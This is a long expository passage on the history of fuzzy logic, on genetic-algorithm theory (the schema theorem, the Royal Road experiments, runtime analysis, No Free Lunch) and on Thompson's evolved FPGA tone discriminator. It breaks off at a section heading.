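Zadeh replied that Elkan's equivalence amounted to the law of the excluded middle, the law that "B or not-B" is always true. In fuzzy logic, as in classical logic, "B or (not-A and not-B)" expands to "(B or not-A) and (B or not-B)". This matches Elkan's other expression, which can be rewritten as "B or not-A", only if "B or not-B" makes no difference to the result, and in fuzzy logic it often does. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets gave the example of someone 1.75 metres tall, who might be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, so that "tall or not tall" also has degree 0.5.

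Dubois and Prade had already published a broader result in 1988, which Elkan cited. No continuous rules for "and", "or" and "not", whether or not they use minimum and maximum, can keep every law of classical logic and also allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The fuzzy researchers had given up some of the laws to keep those degrees.

Elkan argued that giving up the excluded middle was not enough to avoid the collapse. Intuitionistic logic also lacks it, but not-not-(A or not-A) is still a theorem there. Under postulate 3, a double negation has the same degree of truth as the original statement, so using intuitionistic equivalence brings the collapse back. Enrique Ruspini, another fuzzy logic researcher, replied that "not" means something different in intuitionistic logic, and that Elkan had therefore shown only that fuzzy logic was neither classical nor intuitionistic.

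Elkan also worried that an engineer might rewrite a rule in a classically equivalent form without noticing that this changed its degree. This is a hazard, as the 0.7 and 0.6 show, but it comes from misusing the logic and doesn't make the logic inconsistent. Many familiar laws still hold, including the distributive laws and De Morgan's laws. Some useful inference also still works, such as resolution, which combines "A or B" with "not-A or C" to get "B or C". Dubois, Prade and Smets cite a result by R. C. T. Lee that if both premises have degrees above 0.5, the conclusion's degree lies between theirs. The conclusion of a chain of such steps is therefore never less true than the least true premise.

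Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, gave much simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims were unwarranted. Elkan himself had mentioned an equivalence that makes the proof almost immediate. In classical logic all contradictions are equivalent, so "A and not-A" must have the same degree of truth as "B and not-B", which makes the two minimums equal. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) in the mathematics database zbMATH called Elkan's result an "almost obvious fact".

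### Watermelons and expert systems

Elkan also had an objection that did not depend on the theorem. Suppose a program defines a watermelon as something red inside and green outside. The evidence that a particular melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum rule gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the strength should be higher, because the two signs reinforce each other.

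Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that probability would not allow this either. If a watermelon must be both red and green, a melon cannot be more likely to be a watermelon than to be red. Elkan's formula for probabilities gives an answer between 0.3 and 0.5. That range supports his general point better than the melon example does, because the right answer depends on how redness and greenness are related, which cannot be determined from the numbers 0.5 and 0.8.

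Ronald Yager proposed an operator called a uninorm for combining fuzzy degrees. When two values are both above a chosen neutral point, the result is at least as high as either. A uninorm can give the answer Elkan wanted, but the designer must first know that the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. Elkan had said that fixed rules left out this background knowledge.

Elkan also looked for fuzzy expert systems, which apply a large body of knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no abstract reporting a deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. Three of the 16 deployed systems described at a 1993 conference used fuzzy logic in some way, but none used its operators to reason under uncertainty.

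Elkan's critics named counterexamples in their replies, and he checked the ones he could find. Cadiag-2, a medical diagnosis system that both Zadeh and Dubois's group cited, was still in clinical trials. The paper on a scheduling system called OPAL described it as under development. Elkan's search could have missed commercial systems that nobody had written about, but his critics did not give a clear counterexample.

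### Why the controllers worked anyway

Fuzzy controllers clearly worked, so Elkan had to explain why they succeeded with a logic he considered inadequate. They typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. The rules went straight from sensor readings to machine settings, and no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms then tuned the numbers. With so few rules and no chains of inference, it was fairly easy to find which number to change, and a small change had a small effect. Tuning could also make up for a badly chosen formula for "and". Elkan concluded that other numerical rule systems would have worked as well if people had tuned them with the same care.

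Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that fuzziness let controllers work with so few rules, because each vague term covers a wide range of readings and the controller blends neighbouring rules. He also cited multi-level controllers, including one for a helicopter, in which some rules did use the results of others. Elkan accepted that blending was an advantage but noted that other methods did it too.

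Mamdani agreed with Elkan on the main point. He wrote that the industrial success of fuzzy control no more proves fuzzy logic correct than the success of logic circuits proves that George Boole was right about the laws of thought. An application contains too many practical additions to test the theory that inspired it. Mamdani therefore saw no paradox to resolve. Zadeh also said that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of inference, plays a very minor role in control.

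In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded. ALPHA, the simulated fighter pilot, does not fit this distinction well, because its fuzzy systems feed into one another but a genetic algorithm could still tune them all together. Serchuk adds, however, that refuting Elkan does not justify using fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still have to explain why it is the right model of vagueness or uncertainty.

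### Hájek's axioms

The Czech logician Petr Hájek did much to turn fuzzy logic into a proper formal system in his 1998 book *Metamathematics of Fuzzy Logic*. He started with a rule for "and" and derived "if A then B" from it. The degree of "if A then B" is the largest number that can be combined with t(A), using the rule for "and", without the result exceeding t(B). The three main rules for "and" take the minimum of the two degrees, their product, or their sum minus 1, with anything below 0 counted as 0. These rules give Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic, respectively.

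Each of these propositional logics has a short list of axioms. A completeness theorem for each logic guarantees that a formula can be proved from those axioms exactly when it is completely true (has degree 1) whatever the degrees of its parts.

The drawback is that some classical equivalences no longer hold, and which ones fail depends on the system. Łukasiewicz logic has a form of "or" that adds the two degrees, up to a limit of 1, so "A or not-A" is always completely true. But "A and A" is no longer equivalent to A, because if A has degree 0.6, "A and A" has degree 0.2. With these rules, and A and B at 0.3 and 0.4 again, Elkan's two expressions have degrees 1 and 0.7. They are not equivalent here either, so postulate 4 doesn't apply to them and the logic isn't reduced to two truth values.

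Completeness is harder to achieve once the logic includes "all" and "some". Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that no list of axioms a computer could check captures all the valid formulas of Łukasiewicz logic with these words, as the philosopher Jeffry Pelletier pointed out in the 1994 debate. Hájek's completeness theorems for such logics avoid the problem by allowing degrees of truth from a wider class of ordered structures than the numbers from 0 to 1. Scarpellini's result still holds when the degrees are limited to those numbers.

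### Probability and vagueness

Other critics thought that probability theory already did what fuzzy logic was meant to do. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, argued in the 1980s that probability was the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. In one of his arguments, people state numbers for how strongly they believe various claims and receive penalties that depend on which claims turn out to be true. If the penalties are reasonable and the numbers neither follow the rules of probability nor can be converted into numbers that do, then other numbers would have led to a smaller total penalty in every outcome.

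In the 1994 debate, the engineers Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel gave the example of John Doe, whose plane has crashed. Nobody knows whether he survived, so a program gives "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5. It must then give 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and also to "John Doe is both dead and alive", even though he cannot be both. If the penalty is the square of the error, the penalty for the last answer is 0.25 whatever happened to him, while an answer of 0 would have no penalty. They cited the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman to support the view that a machine meant to reason as people do must have the equations of probability built into it.

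Dubois, Prade and Smets answered this kind of example in *Partial Truth is not Uncertainty*, their reply. John Doe is either alive or dead, and the 0.5 measures ignorance about which, while a fuzzy degree is meant to measure vagueness. For ignorance they recommended possibility theory, which Zadeh also invented. In that theory, "alive" and "dead" can both be fully possible, with degree 1, while "alive and dead" has possibility 0, so the minimum is only an upper limit on the possibility of an "and" statement.

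This resolves the John Doe example, but the minimum rule also has trouble with vagueness. Suppose that Ann is slightly taller than Bob, and that they are tall to degrees 0.5 and 0.4. "Bob is tall and Ann is not" then has degree 0.4, although no sensible use of "tall" could make it true. The philosopher Kit Fine raised objections of this kind in 1975. Elkan suggested instead that the degree could be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. If half of them call Ann tall, 40% call Bob tall, and everyone who calls Bob tall also calls Ann tall, then 40% call both tall, as the minimum rule predicts. But nobody says that Bob is tall and Ann is not, so the rule's answer of 0.4 for that statement is wrong.

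William Kahan, a colleague of Zadeh's at Berkeley, made a more sweeping criticism. Dr. Dobb's reports that at one of Zadeh's talks in March 1994, he argued for three minutes that fuzzy logic had no scientific content because no test could refute it. Zadeh told the magazine that classical logic prescribes how people should reason, while fuzzy logic describes how they do, and he compared it to a translator who is not responsible for what the text says. But a description of how people reason can be tested. B. Chandrasekaran, the editor of IEEE Expert, wrote that Willett Kempton's studies of how people classify objects such as mugs and cups raised doubts about whether people follow the rules of fuzzy sets.

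### Three consistent answers

Hájek's logics are all consistent, but they can give different results from the same premises. Suppose that a man 1.90 metres tall is tall to degree 1, and that the rule "if a man of one height is tall, so is a man one centimetre shorter" is true to degree 0.9 at every height. Applying the rule ten times leads to a man of 1.80 metres. In Łukasiewicz logic each step can lower the degree by 0.1, so the guaranteed minimum degree to which he is tall is 0. In product logic the minimum is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and in Gödel logic it is 0.9. All three calculations are correct and all three logics have completeness theorems, but those theorems don't establish which logic to use for height or whether 0.9 was the right degree for the rule.

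In some systems the exact numbers hardly matter. Chandrasekaran describes an experiment on Mycin, a medical diagnosis program whose rules carried numerical degrees of certainty. Gregory Cooper and William Clancey made these numbers much coarser, and the program solved the same cases as well as before, because it had enough medical knowledge to accept or reject most conclusions almost outright. They found this by comparing the program's answers on actual cases. An engineer can likewise test a controller by running the machine, and change a 0.9 to a 0.8 if it overshoots. But a long chain of fuzzy reasoning can't be corrected this way if nobody measures the thing it is about.

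## The Royal Road experiment: how the first theory of genetic algorithms failed its test

Fuzzy controllers ran machines for almost two decades before Tanaka and Sugeno proved their stability theorem, but genetic algorithms had a theorem from the start. John Holland of the University of Michigan published it in 1975, in the book that set out the method, and users came to believe that it explained why the method worked. In the early 1990s Holland, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a problem that should have suited a genetic algorithm perfectly if this explanation was right, but a far simpler program solved it with a tenth of the work.

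### One generation

Suppose that the candidates are strings of six bits and that a string's fitness is the number of ones in it. The population has four strings:

| String | Fitness | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 011000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 000010 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The program draws four parents at random, giving each string a chance proportional to its fitness. The fitnesses add up to 8, so 110100 has a 3/8 chance at each draw and is drawn 1.5 times on average. The last column shows one possible outcome.

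The program then performs crossover. It pairs 110100 with 011000, cuts both after the second bit and swaps the ends, which gives 111000 and 010100. It pairs the other copy of 110100 with 101000 and cuts after the third bit, which gives 110000 and 101100. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a small probability. Suppose it flips only the last bit of 111000, making 111001.

The new strings have fitnesses of 4, 2, 2 and 3, so the average has risen from 2 to 2.75. Selection added two ones to the population and mutation added one. Crossover added none because it only moves ones between strings, but it can gather them in a single string.

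### The schema theorem

Holland's theorem is about schemas, patterns such as 11∗∗∗∗ in which a star stands for either bit. The order of a schema is its number of fixed bits, and its defining length is the distance between the first and last of them. Both 11∗∗∗∗ and 1∗∗∗∗0 have order 2, but their defining lengths are 1 and 5. Every six-bit string matches 64 schemas, since each position in the schema can hold either the string's own bit or a star. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about 64 schemas at once, which Holland called implicit parallelism.

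Let m(t) be the number of strings that fit a schema in generation t, f their average fitness, and F the average fitness of the whole population. The theorem follows from three steps:

1. Each draw picks a string in proportion to its fitness, so the program can expect to pick strings that fit the schema m(t) × f/F times.
2. Crossover happens with probability c and cuts a string of length L at one of L − 1 places. Only a cut between the schema's outermost fixed bits can break it, and there are d such places, where d is the defining length. The schema therefore survives with a probability of at least 1 − cd/(L − 1).
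3. Mutation flips each bit with probability u, so it leaves all of the schema's fixed bits alone with probability (1 − u)ᵒ, where o is the order.

Multiplying these together gives

E[m(t+1)] ≥ m(t) × (f/F) × (1 − cd/(L − 1)) × (1 − u)ᵒ,

where E means the expected value. The result is an inequality because it ignores strings that acquire the schema through crossover or mutation.

In the example, one string fits 11∗∗∗∗, its fitness is 3 and the population's average is 2. With a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.005, the theorem gives an expected count of at least 1 × 1.5 × 0.86 × 0.99, or 1.28. Two strings fit 1∗∗∗∗0, with an average fitness of 2.5, but every cut falls inside this schema, so the lower bound is only 2 × 1.25 × 0.3 × 0.99, or 0.74. In the generation above, both schemas ended up with two strings. The second bound is low partly because the theorem assumes that every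 cut inside a schema destroys it, but crossing 110100 with 101000 preserves 1∗∗∗∗0 because both strings fit it.

The theorem is correct, but it gives only the expected count of a schema after one generation. Applying it again requires the next values of f and F, which depend on the rest of the population. Textbooks often say that schemas of above-average fitness grow exponentially. A schema that kept growing by a factor of 1.28 per generation would fill a population of 128 in about 20 generations, but its advantage would shrink well before that, because F rises towards f as the schema spreads.

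f is also only an estimate, based on the strings in the current population. The 16 possible strings that match 11∗∗∗∗ have an average fitness of 4, but the only one in the population had a fitness of 3. The theorem also holds for any positive fitness function, even a table of random numbers, so we can't use it to tell which problems suit a genetic algorithm.

### The building-block hypothesis

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) also pointed out in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that the theorem does not address how a genetic algorithm discovers new schemas. The theorem includes crossover only as a cause of damage, even though crossover was supposed to be what made the method powerful.

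According to the building-block hypothesis, a genetic algorithm first finds short, low-order schemas of high fitness, and crossover then combines them into longer schemas of even higher fitness. Nobody had derived this from the schema theorem, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote that users generally took it as an article of faith. They also described a "folk theorem" that, on a wide range of difficult problems, crossover makes genetic algorithms better than hill climbers, which improve a single candidate by small changes.

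To test these beliefs, they designed fitness functions that contained building blocks. Their first Royal Road function scored 64-bit strings. Each complete block of eight ones earned 8 points, each complete pair of blocks another 16, each complete half of the string another 32, and the full string another 64.

The first results agreed with the hypothesis. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found it in 50 runs, although each run had 256,000 fitness evaluations, more than three times as many as a typical run of the genetic algorithm. The researchers then removed the intermediate rewards for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but the average fell to 427 generations.

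### Ten times slower than a hill climber

The function R1 has only the eight blocks, and a string's score is 8 times the number of blocks it has completed. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers on R1, running each 200 times. They counted fitness evaluations because these take up nearly all the computing time in most applications.

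Two of the hill climbers changed their current string only when a single flipped bit raised its score. Neither reached the optimum in 256,000 evaluations. One flip can raise the score only if some block already has exactly seven ones, and about 78% of random strings have no such block, so the climbers usually stopped where they started and had to try another random string.

The third program, random-mutation hill climbing, flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if its score is higher or the same. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations, while this hill climber needed 6,179. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, attribute the difference between the hill climbers to the rule about equal scores, which lets the program move across the flat parts of the function until a block happens to fill up.

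The genetic algorithm did badly at least partly because of what the researchers called hitchhiking. In a random starting population of 128 strings, about four will contain a complete block. Suppose one of them has a complete first block and a second block that reads 01101010. Selection favours this string for its first block but copies the whole string, including the four zeros in the second block. The 1992 experiments capped a string's expected offspring at 1.5 per generation, but even at that rate its copies could take over the population in about 12 generations.

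Once nearly every string has the same zeros in its second block, crossover can't remove them because it swaps identical segments. Removing them then depends on mutation. Blocks next to the successful one are affected most, because a cut is less likely to separate them from it. Hitchhiking also explains why the stepping stones did harm. A string with two neighbouring blocks scored 32 points on the original function, against 8 for a string with one, so it spread even faster and wiped out progress elsewhere.

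### A formula for the simpler program

The researchers could calculate how long the hill climber would take. On its own, a block of eight bits takes an average of 301.2 random flips to become all ones. With eight blocks, every flip lands in some unfinished block until the first one is complete, so that also takes about 301.2 evaluations. After that, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and achieves nothing, which makes the wait for the second block longer by a factor of 8/7. The wait for the third is longer by 8/6, and so on. For N blocks of K bits, the total is

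E(K, N) = E(K, 1) × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

where E(K, 1) is the time for a single block. For R1 this comes to 6,549 evaluations, about 6% more than the measured 6,179. A rough calculation suggests that single runs have a standard deviation of about 3,000, so an average over 200 runs has a standard error of about 210, and a gap of 370 could be chance.

They had no comparable formula for the genetic algorithm. They could, however, calculate how fast it would be if it did exactly what the building-block hypothesis described. Their idealised genetic algorithm generates a completely new random string at every step. Whenever a string contains a block that the program doesn't yet have, it copies that block into a saved string. A given block appears in one random string out of 256, and waiting for all eight takes about

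2ᴷ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

evaluations, or 696 for R1. This is roughly N times faster than the hill climber, because each new string is a fresh attempt at all the missing blocks at once, while a single flip tests only one.

The program is useless in practice, because someone has to tell it which blocks to look for, and knowing the blocks means already knowing the answer. It was meant to show what a real genetic algorithm should imitate. Selection has to be strong enough to keep the good blocks but weak enough to limit hitchhiking, and mutation has to supply variety without destroying the blocks already found. Mitchell and colleagues noted that these requirements conflict. They adjusted the settings for R4, a longer function with 128 bits and four levels of reward, and the genetic algorithm reached the third level about twice as often as the hill climber. Neither reached the top level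 within a million evaluations.

### How much hitchhiking explains

A decade later, Howard and Sheppard measured how much of the failure was due to hitchhiking in *The Royal Road Not Taken*. They built a model of the genetic algorithm that recorded only which of the eight blocks each string had completed. In each generation, the model treated the bits of an unfinished block as freshly random, so no zeros could hitchhike. It needed about 18,432 evaluations, while their ordinary genetic algorithm with the same settings needed about 64,490. Hitchhiking accounted for most of the ordinary algorithm's evaluations, but the model without it still needed three times as many as the hill climber.

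Chance caused much of the rest, because in a population of 128 a good block can disappear when none of the strings that carry it happen to be selected. Howard and Sheppard calculated that if these sampling errors were also removed, the search would take about 30 generations, or 3,896 evaluations, fewer than the hill climber needs.

A larger population reduces both problems, but every additional string requires another evaluation in each generation. With about 8,000 strings, the real genetic algorithm took as few generations as the model predicted, but far more evaluations. The best compromise was about 500 strings, which still needed 33,041 evaluations. The comparison with the hill climber might look quite different on a computer that could score a whole population at once.

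The experiments refute the inference that a problem made of building blocks must favour a genetic algorithm over simpler methods. Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to explain which problems suit genetic algorithms. The results are consistent with the schema theorem, which holds on R1 as it does everywhere else. They also do not show that crossover is useless, since it nearly halved the time on the original Royal Road function.

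### Counting the steps

Runtime analysis replaced the first theory. Researchers pick one algorithm and one fitness function, both precisely defined, and prove how the expected number of evaluations needed to find the optimum grows with the string length, n. For example, O(n log n) means that the number grows no faster than some constant times n log n.

The standard first example is OneMax, the fitness function of the six-bit strings above. The algorithm has a single parent, which it copies at each step. It flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy is at least as fit.

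Suppose that the parent has i zeros left. The copy will be better if mutation flips exactly one of these zeros and nothing else, which has a probability of

i × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

The last factor is never below 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so the chance of an improvement is at least i/(en) and the expected wait is at most en/i. The number of zeros never goes up, so adding the waits for i = n, n − 1 and so on down to 1 covers the whole search, even from the worst possible start. The total is at most

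en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which is about en(ln n + 0.58) and therefore O(n log n). For 64 bits, this gives at most 825 evaluations to find one string among 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

This result is much more useful than the schema theorem because it covers the entire search and needs no measurements from the population. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, reports a lower bound that matches the result's main term, en ln n. The bound applies to every algorithm that creates new strings only by flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n, so no arrangement of parents and offspring can do substantially better without another way of producing strings.

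Sudholt proved that a broad class of genetic algorithms with crossover takes at most half as long on OneMax as without crossover, provided the population is not too large. Suppose the parent is 1100 and mutation flips two bits, producing 1010. The fitness is unchanged, so a program without crossover has gained nothing. A genetic algorithm can keep both strings and cross them, taking each bit from either parent at random. The offspring is 1110 one time in four. This is close to what the building-block hypothesis described, with single bits as the blocks, but the saving is only a factor of about two.

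Other proofs are less encouraging. The Simple GA, the algorithm most like Holland's, selects parents in proportion to fitness and replaces the entire population every generation. Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt proved that, with the same kind of crossover, it needs exponential time on OneMax, even just to raise the share of correct bits a fixed percentage above half. With 1,000 bits, a string with 510 ones is only 2% fitter than one with 500, so it is only 2% more likely to be chosen as a parent.

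Their theorem applies to populations smaller than roughly the fourth root of the string length. A population of 1,000 would be small enough only if the strings had at least about a trillion bits, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm fails in normal use. But the schema theorem holds even in these failed searches, so it doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed.

### Functions built for crossover

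Crossover can do much more than halve the time if the fitness function is designed for it. According to *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener were the first to prove this for an example. They called their functions "real royal roads" because the earlier royal road functions had not worked as intended.

Their function for one-point crossover rewards strings in which two thirds of the bits are ones and all the ones form a single block. The optimum is the string of all ones, but strings with more than two thirds ones score badly unless every bit is a one. With six bits, the population might contain 111100 and 001111, and crossing them at the middle gives 111111. Mutation alone would have to change a third of the bits in one step. A genetic algorithm solves the problem in O(n⁴) evaluations, while algorithms that use only mutation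 almost certainly need exponential time.

Much of the recent work uses a function called Jump, also from Jansen and Wegener. It resembles OneMax until only k zeros remain. The score then drops and recovers only at the string of all ones. A program that uses only mutation has to flip all k zeros at once, which takes about nᵏ evaluations.

Crossover can produce the optimum directly from two parents that each have k zeros, all in different places. The parents differ in 2k positions, and the offspring must inherit a one at each, which happens with probability 1/4ᵏ. If n is 100 and k is 4, the chance is one in 256, compared with about one in 260 million for mutation.

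Parents whose zeros are in different places are hard to get, because a population tends to fill up with near copies of one string, as it did on R1. For the ordinary genetic algorithm with a realistic crossover rate, the best proven bound is around nᵏ⁻¹, only a factor of n better than mutation. Researchers have proved running times close to 4ᵏ by adding rules that protect diversity or by changing how the algorithm produces offspring.

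Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, changed only the choice of parents. Their algorithm regularly crosses the two strings that differ most. Most earlier proofs assumed that crossover has no effect on diversity or reduces it, but here crossover helps preserve diversity. Mutation occasionally produces a pair further apart than any before, and crossover then creates more pairs at the same distance, so the population is unlikely to lose the added diversity. They prove a running time of O(4ᵏ n log n), although the abstract has an extra factor of k.

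The theorem requires k to be between 2 and n/3, a population above a certain size, and a high enough chance of choosing the most distant pair. The proof sets a constant in the population size to at least 640. With 100 bits and k equal to 4, the population must have at least 190,000 strings, each of which has to be evaluated at the start. The algorithm may work with far fewer, since researchers choose such constants to complete a proof, not to give practical advice. But the theorem establishes an advantage only for sufficiently long strings, and an engineer can't tell from it whether 100 bits is long enough.

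*Many-Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (Opris, 2026) extends the real royal roads to problems with several conflicting goals. The aim is to find the whole set of best compromises, meaning solutions that can't improve on one goal without losing on another. For a fixed number of goals, the widely used algorithm NSGA-III finds them all in polynomial time with crossover, but needs exponential time to find even one without it. The population has to be large enough to hold all the compromises, a condition that works out to at least 9,261 strings for four goals and 100 bits.

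Jump also avoids a problem that real searches are likely to have. In *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover*, Lengler and Offermann (2025) point out that crossover usually reduces the diversity it depends on, because an offspring is on average only half as far from either parent as the parents are from each other. This does no harm on Jump, because the one crossover that matters ends the search. They instead studied LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero and so requires many successive improvements.

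Their algorithm has a population of just two. When crossover produces a better string, the program looks for a small part of the change that gives most of the benefit and keeps only that part. They proved that it takes about n^(5/3) evaluations, apart from a logarithmic factor, while standard genetic algorithms take about n². They warn that it is easy to invent an algorithm that excels on one such function and fails elsewhere. In their experiments on other functions, the new algorithm was competitive but not always the best.

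Some speed-ups do not come from crossover. In *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) analysed programs that evolve other programs. The task is to produce the largest possible number from one constant by addition and multiplication, within a fixed depth. A program in tree form has to write out every repeated calculation, so a tree of depth 10 can have 2,047 nodes. The Cartesian form can reuse a result and needs only about one node per level.

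They proved that a search by mutation alone finds the best Cartesian program in O(log⁹ n) steps, where n is the size of the equivalent tree. The known bound for evolving the tree itself is O(n log n). This is an exponential improvement, but the ninth power is so large that log⁹ n is smaller than n log n only when the tree has more than about ten trillion nodes, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2. The bound for trees has a matching lower bound, so it can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The Cartesian search may be much faster than its bound suggests, because that bound is only an upper limit.

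### No Free Lunch

No theory could have shown that genetic algorithms are better on every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 with their No Free Lunch theorem. If two search algorithms never evaluate the same candidate twice, their performance after the same number of evaluations is equal when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates.

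Strings of two bits show why. There are four of them, and if each can have a fitness of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. An algorithm that evaluates 00 and then 11 finds a 1 on 12 of these functions, and one that evaluates 01 and then 10 also finds a 1 on 12. Using the first result to choose the second string makes no difference, because each unseen string has a fitness of 1 in exactly half of the functions that match the results so far. The same argument works for longer strings and more levels of fitness.

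Therefore, a program that always moves to the worst neighbouring string does as well, on average, as one that always moves to the best. Worse performance on other functions must also offset the hill climber's advantage on R1, if one counts only evaluations of new strings.

The theorem's weakness is that it averages over every possible function with equal weight. Almost all of these functions are tables of unrelated numbers. For 64-bit strings and R1's nine possible scores, writing down a typical one would take about seven million terabytes, while a single sentence can define R1. People who want to optimise something usually have a fitness function that a reasonably short program can compute, and small changes to a design often have small effects on its score. The theorem allows one method to be better than another on problems like these, but any advantage must come from a match between the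 algorithm and some regularity in the problem, which the theorem doesn't identify.

### The distance to practice

Researchers in runtime analysis look for such matches one function at a time, and nobody needs to optimise most of the functions they study. For example, they already know that the best string on OneMax, Jump or R1 is all ones. They have proved that crossover helps with a few recognisable problems, such as graph colouring and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, but these proofs depend heavily on the details of each problem.

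Opris and Antipov write that genetic algorithms with crossover are still not well understood, more than 25 years after the first proof that crossover can help. Opris describes rigorous analysis as lagging far behind practice, and Dang and colleagues call the evolution of programs largely experimental. Some ideas have nevertheless moved from theory into practice. Lengler and Offermann mention mutation operators that occasionally flip many bits at once, and rules that adjust an algorithm's settings during the search.

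Most of these theorems also give only the expected time to reach the optimum, whereas practitioners want to know how good their best design will be after a fixed number of evaluations. An engineer evolving a circuit, or a company evolving programs with a language model, normally has no formula for fitness and has to measure it by running each candidate. They can rarely tell whether a design is the best possible, so they stop when one is good enough or the money runs out.

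## Two evolved designs: Thompson's circuit and AlphaEvolve's programs

Researchers who can't predict how an evolutionary search will go can still examine the design it produces, but what they can learn depends on the design. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that worked almost perfectly, but he never fully explained how. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, evolves computer programs, and a patient reader could check some of its results by hand.

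### A circuit without a clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into the chip's memory. He explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that he gave the genetic algorithm a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit's input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and its output was supposed to hold steady at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

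The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every thousandth of a second and the other every ten-thousandth. Many people thought that 100 such cells could not tell the tones apart.

The search started with 50 random strings. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured how far the average output voltage differed between the tones. Each new generation contained the best string, unchanged, and 49 new strings bred by crossover and mutation, with an average of 2.7 flipped bits per string. Thompson ran 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, making about 250,000 tests in a space of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

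The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. Later the oscilloscope showed waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, and around generation 4,100 the last stray spikes disappeared. In earlier experiments, the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, and those searches failed. Thompson concluded that the score had to reward very small improvements, and that designing such a score could itself be hard.

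### Cells connected to nothing

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires could affect it. Next he fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding most of these constant caused slight faults, such as an occasional stray pulse. Holding one constant severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result and its only working connections were two that passed straight through it. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a logic diagram.

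A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and its output acts as a 0 or a 1 only because designers give it time to settle at one extreme. They also forbid loops that could change a gate's input before it has settled. The genetic algorithm did not have these constraints and scored the circuits only on their output, so it could use anything the transistors did.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months on the circuit. They found that whenever the input went high, every loop in the circuit settled into a fixed state almost immediately. The input then stayed high for 500 millionths of a second for a 1 kHz tone and 50 millionths for a 10 kHz tone. The output took the correct value within 0.2 millionths of a second after the input dropped. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of the pulse, even though nothing in it seemed to happen during the pulse.

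They found no hidden activity when they monitored the power consumption, routed internal signals out of the chip one at a time, and built a detector for very short pulses. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance slowly charged or drained during the pulse, which changed how one group of loops began to oscillate afterwards. They could explain how the rest of the circuit turned that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells, which lay beside the wires carrying the signal, affected its timing. Gordon and Bentley reviewed this work in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a survey of the field, and in a later chapter, *Evolving Hardware*, they still described some of the circuit's mechanisms as not completely understood.

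Even this partial explanation supported the circuit's reliability in a way that testing could not. A simple circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, and five-second tests would be very unlikely to reveal it. But each high half of the input wave forced the loops back to the same state, so Thompson and Layzell could argue, though not prove, that such a long-delayed failure was very unlikely.

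### Heat, position and other chips

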